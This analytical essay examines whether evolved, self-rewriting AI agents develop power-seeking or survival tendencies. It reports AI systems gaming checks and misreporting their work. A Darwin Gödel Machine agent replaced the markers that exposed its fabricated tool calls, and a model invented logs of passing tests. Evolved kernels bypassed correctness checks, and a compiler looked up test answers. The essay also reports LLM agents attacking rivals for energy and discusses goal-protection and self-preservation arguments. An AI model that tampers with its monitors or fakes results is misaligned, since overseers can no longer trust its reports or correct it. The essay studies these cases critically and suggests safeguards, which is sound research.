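Even a modest goal might lead an agent to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it could keep using extra resources to check its work. Each check is worth less than the last, but if acquiring resources has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop. The agent would look acquisitive, although this behavior would disappear if extra resources stopped helping with the goal. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. We wouldn't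 say that people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing helps most of them get what they want.

On this view, the Darwin Gödel Machine matters only if it produces more capable planners. It may do so slightly, since an agent that summarises long conversations and learns from its failed attempts can pursue one problem for longer. A later edit could also add memory that lasts across tasks, which would bring the agent closer to meeting the first condition. But human engineers could build the same features, and the resulting agent would be just as worrying.

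### From useful to likely

Having a reason to acquire something is different from being likely to go after it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that defenders of the thesis often run together:

- **Goal Realization.** Some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
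- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI depends on a claim called Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish that claim. He doesn't claim to have shown that it's false. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

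In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow similarly argues that being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but becoming one would take more time than the money is worth to him. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. A coding agent with one bug to fix and a strict time limit is much more like the milk deliverer than the sand counter.

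Some researchers have tried to put the thesis on firmer ground with mathematics. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a situation $s$ as

$$\text{Power}_c(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;E_{R\sim c}\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$R$ is a reward function, which assigns a value to every situation, and $c$ describes our uncertainty about which reward function the agent has. $V_R^*$ is the most reward the agent could collect starting from $s$, and $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to later rewards. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current situation, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. Roughly, an agent has power if it could expect to do well from its current position whatever its goals were.

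Turner and colleagues prove that situations that offer an agent more options tend to give it more power, and that an agent usually does best by keeping its options open. In a simplified case, a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in one of two places. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and in four of them the best outcome is in the room, so most reward functions in this case make staying on the better choice.

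Thorstad replies with a case he calls Dreamland. Suppose we replace shutdown with ten harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, and which it can move between but never leave. There are now 12 outcomes, and the best is in Dreamland in ten-twelfths of the possible orders. If counting orders predicts behaviour, we could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that counting sheep is much the same as being off, the count was already a poor guide to behaviour. Thorstad adds that real agents don't get their goals at random. He could in theory have valued robbing an old lady more than helping her across the street, but it isn't just luck that he doesn't.

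This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It is weaker against the informal argument, which is about what would be useful for the particular goal an agent has. But Gallow's results count against that argument too. He assumes that an AI's desires are a random draw from all possible desires and asks which choices they would favour. He finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping its current desires and having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. In a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, published in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out that the random draw is a questionable assumption, because human intentions and training will constrain the goals that AI systems have.

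More sympathetic writers have also become cautious. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allow that AIs might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without wiping out every rival.

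However, an acquisitive disposition could be far milder than anything in Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. For example, an agent that routinely reserves machine time it never uses has an acquisitive disposition but threatens nobody. Thorstad's argument leaves this possibility largely open. He thinks Goal Pursuit is harder to establish than Goal Realization, but he also says that most of us sometimes pursue money and other forms of power.

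### Whether AI will have lasting goals

Boudry disputes the first condition. He argues that speculating about superintelligence requires knowledge of both machine learning and what it means to have goals or interests, which psychologists and biologists have studied. Without the latter, he says, people project their own evolved nature onto machines that don't exist yet. In Boudry's view, almost all the frightening scenarios assume that an AI will be a single agent with persistent drives. He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects that even a superintelligent AI would sit and wait for input. He also cites Drexler's point that an AI "system" may really be dozens of models, each of which does a brief task and then stops.

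The charge of speculation is partly fair, since Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned mostly about idealised agents and had few real ones to observe. But waiting for input offers little protection once someone gives the AI a long job. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to run an online shop for a year. The shopkeeper has supplied a goal that extends into the future, and an agent that plans well could infer, even without a sense of self, that it can't run the shop while switched off.

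People also have good reasons to build such agents. Bales and colleagues summarise Joe Carlsmith's argument that systems that pursue goals competently are very useful, so designers may create them on purpose, and that training on complex tasks may produce them by accident. A commenter on Boudry's essay wrote that agents now pursue goals for about an hour at a time, but that this period doubles roughly every seven months.

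This seems to me the best reply to Boudry, but it shows only that the first condition could be met.

An agent can work on a long task without valuing its completion above everything else, and Drexler argues that it is both possible and desirable to build advanced AI without goals that would lead to a drive for power. Still, the reply weakens the optimists' claim that AI will lack such a drive unless someone builds one in, because building in a lasting goal might be enough to produce it.

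### Whether an agent would agree to change itself

Systems that rewrite themselves look like a good test of the thesis, because it includes a prediction about self-modification. Omohundro expects AI to want to improve itself, since a better algorithm helps with everything it does afterwards. He also expects it to be careful about what it changes, and predicts that almost all systems will protect their goals from modification. If a change turned an agent that loves books into one that burns them, the new agent would work against what the old one valued. He allows a few unusual exceptions, such as an agent that deletes part of its goal to save storage, or one that adopts a desire for revenge to deter attackers. Bostrom adds that the prediction covers only final goals, and that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns.

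The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes this reasoning further. Suppose that developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal because that is how it earned the rewards. It then uses the same rewards to train a more capable successor, which discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but by the first AI's standards it is wasting metal. The same could happen if the first AI retrained itself. It couldn't simply copy its goals into the new version, because they are spread over billions of parameters that it can't interpret.

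Salib concludes that an AI which understands this danger will probably decline to improve itself until it can control what the improved version values. An AI that could improve itself before it could recognise the risk would go ahead, but Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest of the abilities involved. He also considers some improvements, such as faster hardware, less risky than retraining. By contrast, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, predicts that AIs which can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal.

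The same style of reasoning therefore supports either self-improvement or refusing it, depending on how hard it is to preserve a goal through the change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This is compatible with Gallow's finding that agents are biased towards keeping their desires, because agents can tend to do something that rationality doesn't require.

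The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrite themselves when told to, but this is weak evidence against Omohundro and Salib, mainly because the agents have no goal that outlasts a task. An agent receives a request to change its own code as another programming problem, and it has nothing left to protect when it finishes. The edits also concern tools and workflow, which an agent protecting its goals would have little reason to defend. Any lasting preferences are more likely to be in the foundation model, which stays frozen. The agent also edits a copy of itself, so the original survives in the archive.

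Selection weakens the evidence further. An agent that fixed other people's code but refused to change its own would leave no working children. So even if some agents were reluctant to modify themselves, the surviving lineages should consist of agents that comply. The reluctance Salib describes might therefore slow an individual AI without slowing a system that breeds many.

A better test would be to give an agent a goal that persists across many tasks, and then ask it to make two edits of similar size and difficulty, one to a tool and one to the goal. If the agent edited the tool but resisted editing the goal, that would support Omohundro's prediction.

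### Dispositions that come from the model

If an evolved agent did turn out to be acquisitive, the cause might be its foundation model rather than evolution or planning. The model determines what the agent does at each step and has habits learned from human writing and later training, so most of the agent's dispositions plausibly come from it. The Self-Taught Optimizer offers some support, since attempts to run code outside the sandbox appeared in its rewrites without any generations of selection.

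Natural selection can influence language models indirectly, through human writing. Humans evolved a desire for status and resources and wrote about it at length, and models learned to continue what they wrote. Bostrom lists inheritance from humans as one way to predict an AI's motives, although he has in mind a digital copy of a human brain, which would resemble a person much more closely than a language model does. Boudry's distinction between mimicking a selfish character and having selfish goals may not matter much for an agent that can run commands. An agent that copies itself to another server in imitation of a rogue AI from a story has still made the copy. But such imitation would count as an acquisitive disposition only if it persisted across unrelated tasks.

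Later training can also produce habits that nobody intended. Bales and colleagues describe an AI that Rohin Shah and colleagues trained to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields for protection, and it kept collecting them in places without monsters, where they were useless. This is a small example of an acquisitive disposition that natural selection didn't produce and no designer wanted. Thorstad objects that such examples come from very simple systems, and that broadly trained models are less likely to make these mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's answer is limited evidence of what an agent would do during a long task, but an evolved agent could inherit restraint from its model as easily as it could inherit greed.

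Swapping the model while keeping the scaffold would help to show whether a drive for resources comes from the model or the evolved scaffold. Researchers would run the first scaffold and the evolved scaffold with each of two models, on tasks where extra resources can't raise the score, and count how often each agent reserved machine time it never used. The percentages below are invented to show what different results would look like.

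| Source of the tendency | First scaffold, model A | Evolved scaffold, model A | First scaffold, model B | Evolved scaffold, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| The evolved scaffold | 2% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| The evolved scaffold combined with model A | 2% | 20% | 2% | 2% |

Even a clear result would leave some doubt about whether selection caused the tendency. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 proposed the edits and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, so a tendency in the evolved scaffold could reflect those models' habits even if it never helped an agent reproduce. To check, researchers could evolve a second set of scaffolds with the same number of edits but choose the parents at random. If the tendency appeared just as often in that set, selection on test scores probably didn't cause it.

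Zhang and colleagues have already run most of the swap. In their transfer tests, they ran both scaffolds with other models, but measured only the share of coding tasks each agent solved. Those scores don't show whether any agent took more resources than it needed, left processes running or tried to avoid being stopped, and the agents had few opportunities to do so in the sandbox.

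## What the removed hallucination markers show

Nobody has measured whether evolved agents take more than they need, but Zhang and colleagues caught one disabling a check on its own behaviour. This happened in a side experiment that used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix a fault in its foundation model.

### An attempt to stop fabricated tool calls

The fault appeared when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history to read, including every earlier tool call and its result. Instead of calling a tool, the model would sometimes write out a call and an invented result as ordinary text. In one case, while working on Django, it wrote that six tests of a database feature had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run no tests. It explained what each test had verified and said the short time was expected. Sakana AI adds that the model later read the fake log, so the agent treated its change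 as having passed.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the usual coding score with one for avoiding these fabrications, known as hallucinations. They ran the system for 150 iterations, nearly twice as many as in the main experiments, but tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, because a model that fabricates on one task will probably do so on others. On each task, an agent earned one point if its log contained no fabricated calls, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. The agent's score was its average over the three tasks.

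To detect fabrications, the agent's code wrote markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A checking function then searched for those markers in the text the model itself had written. A marker there meant the model had imitated a tool call. The method works only while the agent's code keeps writing genuine markers. Without any to copy, a fabricated call would presumably contain none, and the function would not detect it.

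Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents and told them not to change the markers. But the code that wrote the markers was part of the agent, and the agents' job was to rewrite that code.

Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest score of the run, which is consistent with full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors first improved the records of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a fabricated call from the model's text when no tool had run. Deleting the call also removes what the checking function looks for, but it should prevent much of the harm by keeping the false result out of what the model reads next. Zhang and colleagues concluded that agent 96 had reduced the problem to some extent without objective hacking.

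Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. Instead of writing the markers, its code recorded the same events in a different form, so the checking function detected no fabrications even though the underlying fault remained.

### What accounts of the case get wrong

Only the removal of the markers was objective hacking, though Sakana AI's announcement gives the fabricated test logs as an example of the system hacking its reward function. The tendency to fabricate came from the frozen model, not from selection. A fake log also couldn't directly raise an agent's score on SWE-bench, because the benchmark runs its own tests on the finished code. If anything, a fake log of passing tests makes an agent more likely to submit a broken fix.

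The Decoder reported that the system "deliberately removed" the markers. Zhang and colleagues say that the agent removed them despite instructions, which is consistent with a deliberate act but doesn't prove it was one. Agent 114 also couldn't see the checking functions, so it couldn't have studied them to find a way around them.

Zhang and colleagues say that objective hacking was more frequent when agents could see the functions, but they give no rate for either condition. Sakana AI says that agents removed the markers "in some cases", and the paper documents one such case. So we don't know how often an agent in this experiment would cheat.

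### Evasion, accident or habit

The most alarming explanation is that the model writing the edit worked out that the markers exposed fabrications and deliberately removed them to raise the score. The new code has a comment about using a structured format "instead of text markers", so the model evidently knew it was replacing them. It did so despite an instruction not to. Hacking was also more common when the checks were visible, which fits this explanation because a model can more easily target a check it can read.

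But the edit also looks like ordinary tidying. The new code puts a tool's name, input and result into one labelled record instead of adding a separate entry for each. o1 could have asked for better logging, which would have been sensible (agent 96's ancestors improved their logs too), and Claude could have made that change while neglecting the instruction about markers. On this reading, Claude knew it was replacing the markers but didn't know this would leave the checking function unable to detect hallucinations.

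A search makes such accidents matter more. If 1% of edits dropped the markers by accident, a run of 150 iterations would have about a 78% chance of including at least one such edit. The scoring would then rank the resulting agent at or near the top, even though no model had tried to cheat.

It is less clear whether the cheat could then have spread. In the main experiments, the system never chooses an agent with a perfect score as a parent. If this run applied the same rule to a score of 2.0, agent 114 could not have been chosen, while an agent whose cheat earned 1.9 would have had one of the best chances of becoming a parent.

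The behaviour might also come from the underlying model, which could have learned in training to produce work that looks successful. Coding agents that were not produced by evolution sometimes cheat too. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building 30 pieces of software, ranging from a small text parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, and many did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for more capable models but did not disappear.

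Zhao and colleagues seem to go too far in treating the whole gap as a measure of cheating, because parts of a program that work separately often fail together for innocent reasons. In one of their examples, which is harder to excuse, an agent asked to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) produced 2,900 lines that recognised the test inputs and looked up the answers.

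These explanations overlap, since a habit learned in training could show up as either carelessness or evasion. The most direct evidence would be o1's request and the transcript of Claude writing the edit, but Zhang and colleagues print the edit without them.

An experiment could also help distinguish carelessness from evasion. Researchers could give Claude 3.5 Sonnet the code of agent 114's parent and the same request several hundred times, without selecting among the results. Every trial would forbid changes to the markers. Half would say that the markers affect the agent's score, and the other half that another program needs them for an unrelated purpose. If Claude removed the markers equally often in both, carelessness would be the better explanation. If it removed them much more often when told they affected the score, that would point to evasion. Repeating the trials with other models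 would show whether the behavior was specific to Claude.

### Cheating by programs that are not agents

Evolution can produce behaviour that looks cunning even without a language model. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Jeff Clune later worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Several of the anecdotes concern GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving them and scores each version by the tests it passes. Given a broken sorting program, GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list. This version passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

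In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched answers stored in a set of files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that program and to the others in its population.

The nearest parallel to deception comes from an experiment by Charles Ofria on small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they received them. Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, but the programs then evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up copying, so some still passed the test. He eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage.

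Ofria's test removed the fast copiers it could detect and left the others, without any of the programs planning to mislead him. This makes it more plausible that agent 114's cheat arose by accident, because selection can favor variants that get around a test even if none of them understands its weakness. We can't estimate from these anecdotes how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising.

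In a more recent case, language models wrote the variants. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer evolved kernels, short programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. In February 2025 the company announced that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that outside analysts could not confirm the gains. Sakana AI then admitted that some kernels had bypassed the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluation code. The company apologised and promised to revise its results.

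In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) later examined 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing problems. Their evolved kernels ran 3.13 times as fast as the ordinary code on average, but only 1.49 times as fast after the team excluded tasks with flaws such as a needlessly slow baseline. One kernel was about 124 times faster because it skipped the calculation and wrote 1.0.

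That kernel exploited a badly designed task in which the correct answer was always 1. Avoiding the correctness check is worse, since it lets wrong answers pass. In both cases a static program was evolved, so we can learn little from either about how an agent behaves.

### When the instruments are part of the agent

Static programs can exploit a flawed test, and one of GenProg's destroyed the files that its test relied on. Agency adds the ability to edit the instruments that monitor the agent. GenProg's program could delete the answer files because the experimenters had left them within reach, and they could fix this by forbidding deletion. Agent 114's markers were in the code that it was supposed to improve, so Zhang and colleagues could not have forbidden all edits to that code without making the experiment impossible.

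Any children of agent 114 would also inherit the edit and start without the markers, so the checking function would tend to give the whole branch clean results. A later agent in that branch might constantly fabricate tool calls without anyone noticing from the scores.

A simple precaution would be to keep a record of tool calls where the agents can't edit it. For instance, the program that runs the tools could list the real calls, and a reviewer could compare that list with the calls described in the agent's log. This would defeat agent 114's method, but not every way of gaming a score.

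Agents that can edit how they are scored don't always cheat. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, evolved an agent that does machine-learning research. In an eight-day run, their system tried 99 rewrites of the agent and accepted seven. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The final agent contained a patch that prevented this, which Srikanth and colleagues describe as repairing the evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair seems legitimate, but it would also tend to raise the agent's score, so it isn't evidence that the agent preferred honest measurement.

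Their measurements of cheating are more informative. They asked the first, middle and final agents from the run to write faster kernels, a kind of task not used in selection, then checked whether the speed gains held up when the kernels were used to train a model. In 55% of 38 cases, the first agent's gains did not hold up as an honest improvement should. The rate was 39% for the middle agent, 32% for the final one and 39% for the company's human-designed agent.

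The fall from 55% to 32% is nine cases out of 38, which is suggestive but not conclusive. It is still evidence against the idea that selecting agents by score always makes them cheat more. The choice of score may explain the difference, because this system selected agents on private results they could not see while working. The final agent's prompts also reminded the model that a private test would decide its score. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites reduced the cheating.

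### How common tampering is in whole runs

The broadest measurement so far comes from Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*. They used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to search the published runs of several systems for edits that broke a rule of sound testing or record-keeping, such as one that overwrites a measured accuracy with 100% before saving it. One of these systems, AFlow, searches for better workflows instead of evolving agents that rewrite themselves.

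| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Where findings were most common |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | 84.6% | Running the agent |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | Evaluating results |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | Recording results |
| AFlow | 18.3% | Evaluating results |

Wang and colleagues define a finding regardless of the model's intent or whether the edit helped the agent, so these figures don't mean that the Darwin Gödel Machine cheated in 63% of its iterations. Meta Agent Search has the highest rate, although its agents only answer questions and do not write their successors. Many of its findings may be coding faults that benefited no one.

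The auditor also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested it by planting edits in real code, and it found 74.9% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that error rate, it would flag at least one edit in about 48% of changes made up of ten harmless edits. The real false-alarm rate is probably lower, because the planted harmless edits closely resembled bad ones and ordinary edits should be easier to recognize as harmless. But the share of iterations with a finding could still be well above the share with real tampering.

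About 30% of Wang and colleagues' findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine concerned code that records results, the kind of code agent 114 changed. They audited the main runs, where the benchmark's tests determined the score and altering a log could not directly improve it. If many of these findings are genuine, the models often damaged records when there was little to gain. That supports the view that agent 114's edit was careless, though it doesn't rule out evasion.

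The audit gives no clear sign that selection favoured such edits either. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged 1.18 findings per iteration, so six typical edits, the number in the best SWE-bench agent's lineage, would add about seven. Its final best agents had 3.5 on average. This comparison is rough, because lineages differ in length and later edits may have undone earlier faults. A proper test would compare these runs with runs that choose parents at random.

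Some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agents, dozens of iterations later. When nobody is checking for a fault, inheritance can preserve it even if selection doesn't favour it.

### Cheating that acquires nothing

Agent 114's cheat didn't gain it machine time, access to other computers or influence over people. It didn't prolong the agent's existence either, since the archive keeps every working agent whatever its score. A single edit also doesn't show that the agent tends to cheat. Researchers would have to find it disabling checks across unrelated tasks to show that, and they would need a different kind of evidence to show a drive for resources or power.

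Cheating could still help an acquisitive disposition spread. Suppose operators deduct points for machine time, as the cost and speed terms in Robeyns and colleagues' formula effectively do, but rely on a log that the agent's own code keeps. An edit that left some machine time out of the log would raise the score, even if its only purpose was to simplify the code. The agent's descendants could then use more machine time without losing points, and selection would no longer work against a habit of taking too much. To detect such a habit, the operators would need a log that the agents could not edit.

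## Whether selection rewards gaining resources or surviving

Whether evolution favours taking resources or resisting removal could depend on what the selection rewards, on what is evolving, or on both. Existing systems differ in both respects, so they allow a rough comparison:

| | People set the criteria | Selection arises from the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program | AlphaEvolve, where programs compete on a user's problem | Tierra, where programs copy themselves in a crowded memory |
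| Agent built on a language model | Darwin Gödel Machine, where agents compete on coding tests | Simulations in which agents need food to survive |

The columns match the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. Resource-taking should appear only in the bottom row if being an agent matters most, and in the right-hand column if the type of selection matters most. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation, but both examples in the right-hand column fit the table imperfectly.

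### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra because biologists had only one example of life to study, life on Earth. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra as a simulated computer whose memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one program, 80 instructions long, that only copies itself. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running for a short time. Processor time stands in for energy, and memory for space. The processors occasionally make errors, so some copies differ from their parents. At most 750 programs of the original size fit in the memory, so competition for space starts early.

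Program variants become common by making more copies of themselves than the others do, and nobody scores them. Ray thought the lack of scoring was essential, because organisms under artificial selection are "not free to invent their own fitness functions", meaning that the experimenter has already decided what counts as success.

A later version of the paper, Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, reports that tens of thousands of different self-copying programs evolved from the first one. Some were parasites, which had lost their own copying code and used the instructions of nearby hosts, according to the California Academy of Sciences.

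Tierra's design makes parasitism fairly easy. A program can write only in its own block of memory, but it can run instructions that belong to a neighbour. To jump to another piece of code, it gives a short pattern instead of an address, and the computer searches in both directions for the nearest match. A program that has lost its copying routine may therefore end up running its neighbour's. Such a parasite is also shorter than its host, so it takes less time to copy.

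Hosts then evolved immunity, and parasites evolved ways around it. Hyper-parasites evolved next, and they used the parasites to reproduce and drove them to extinction. The remaining programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats eventually invaded the groups.

The University of Delaware Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992) called some of these programs freeloaders and sticky-fingered cheaters. The words describe only what the programs did to their neighbours, since a program of a few dozen instructions is too simple to have a motive. AlphaEvolve's programs can be far more sophisticated, but taking a neighbour's processor time would not raise a graph's score. This suggests that how selection works matters more than whether the evolving thing is an agent.

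The comparison is imperfect because Tierra's programs differ from AlphaEvolve's in more than who selects them. They also copy themselves, so they aren't static programs in the strict sense. Ray thought self-copying and free selection went together, because if programs don't copy themselves, the experimenter has to decide which ones to copy. But self-copying doesn't require free selection. Charles Ofria's programs copied themselves while he deleted the fastest copiers, and they still evolved to copy faster by getting around his test. When faster copying leads to more descendants, a human rule against it may not be enough to prevent it.

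Tierra also provides little evidence about dispositions, because its parasites have only one environment and so can't show a tendency that persists across unrelated tasks. It does show that selection can favour taking resources from others, even in programs far too simple to plan.

### Breeding for survival in Core War

Core War is a game from 1984 in which programs called warriors try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Ray doubted that warriors would ever evolve, because a random change to ordinary machine code nearly always breaks it. He calculated that some versions of Core War's language have about 100 billion possible instructions, counting the numbers that go with them, whereas Tierra's language has 32. Researchers later did evolve warriors, but mostly for small versions of the game. Language models help because their changes are more likely than random ones to produce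 a working program.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors. The warriors share one memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and each runs one instruction per turn. Code and data occupy the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite a rival's code with an instruction that kills whatever tries to run it. In a battle between $N$ warriors that lasts $T$ steps, warrior $i$ scores

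$$F_i=\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{A_i(\tau)}{\sum_j A_j(\tau)}$$

where $A_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the warrior is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if it isn't. At each step, the surviving warriors divide a fixed reward equally. If two warriors both last to the end, each scores 1. If one crashes the other halfway through, the winner scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. The rule therefore rewards warriors both for surviving and for eliminating rivals.

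Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. At least one evolved warrior could beat or tie with each of 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but the average evolved warrior could do so against only 27.9%, so most were specialists. In a longer experiment, where each new warrior had to beat the champions of earlier rounds, the warriors became better against opponents they had never met. Across 96 runs with different starting points, their behaviour also grew more alike, while their code stayed just as varied. This convergence was weak and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs.

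The most successful warriors ran many threads, which are separate lines of execution within one program. An opponent has to stop every thread to kill the warrior. Extra threads don't bring extra processor time, because each warrior gets one instruction per turn however many threads it has. The best warriors also used relatively little of the memory, although among warriors with few threads, those that used more memory did better. So selection for survival mainly favoured having backups rather than taking as much as possible.

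Core War doesn't fit neatly into either column of the table. Kumar and colleagues wrote the scoring rule, and their software selected which warriors to modify, so the warriors are domesticated by Boudry's standard. But the rule gives them higher scores for outliving their rivals, and they evolved to be hard to kill. Whether survival leads to more descendants seems to matter more than whether a person made the rule.

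### Language-model agents that need food

The remaining cell of the table would be the most informative, because it combines agents with selection by the environment. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, come closest to filling it. They put agents based on eight language models on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses one unit of energy to stay where it is and two to move, and it gains 50 from each food source. It dies when its energy runs out. It can also give energy to others, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami explained these rules to the agents but didn't tell them to survive.

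In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Masumori and Ikegami repeated the test with one extra sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In another test, they ordered an agent to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned it that stepping on the poison would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
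|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83.3% |

"Genuine survival instincts" seems too strong a description of this evidence, though Masumori and Ikegami use it. A survival instinct should appear in both the food test and the poison test, and only GPT-4o clearly shows it in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but always walked into the poison when ordered to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused the poison, but it never attacked and gave energy away in 83.3% of the food trials. Refusing the poison is also ambiguous, because an agent that expects to die on the way may refuse only because it is unlikely to bring back the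 treasure.

The samples are small too. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

For the argument from evolution, the bigger problem is that nothing in this simulation evolves. Agents can reproduce, and in a separate experiment with plenty of food, agents based on GPT-4o mini multiplied rapidly although nobody had told them to. But Masumori and Ikegami describe no differences that parents pass on to their offspring. Every agent in a run uses the same model and the same basic instructions, so selection has nothing to work on. (Reproduction was also on the list of available actions, so a model that picks a sensible-looking option from the list would sometimes choose it.)

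Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. Their instructions also resemble a survival story, with agents that "die" and can "attack and kill" each other. Milder words for attacking made little difference in preliminary trials, but the sentence about a game may have changed GPT-4o's behaviour a great deal. The simulation therefore shows how language models behave when taking resources would benefit them, but not what such an environment would breed. That question is also harder to answer because agents may take resources in the first generation, before selection has had any effect.

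### What the Darwin Gödel Machine rewards

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents do inherit differences, and its selection formula is explicit, so we can calculate which changes it would favour. The formula gives each agent a weight, based on its test score and its number of working children, that sets its chance of becoming a parent. Suppose an agent scores 0.40, and compare it with altered versions that have the same number of children:

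| Change | New score | Effect on selection weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uses twice the computing time and solves more tasks | 0.45 | Up 40% |
| Uses twice the computing time and solves no more tasks | 0.40 | None |
| Uses half the computing time and solves slightly fewer tasks | 0.39 | Down 7% |
| Becomes harder to switch off | 0.40 | None |

The part of the weight that depends on the score rises from 0.269 at a score of 0.40 to 0.378 at 0.45, which gives the 40% increase. The formula has no term for computing time, so doubling it doesn't in itself lower the agent's weight. Using more computing time therefore increases the weight if it raises the score at all, but not otherwise. Saving computing time reduces the weight if it lowers the score by even one percentage point.

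The formula that Robeyns and colleagues use would score the first change very differently, because it subtracts points for cost and time. Even ignoring time, doubling an agent's spending to gain five percentage points raises the score only if the agent was spending less than $1 per problem. Testing a Darwin Gödel Machine agent on SWE-bench cost nearly $6 per task, so at that price the change would lower its score.

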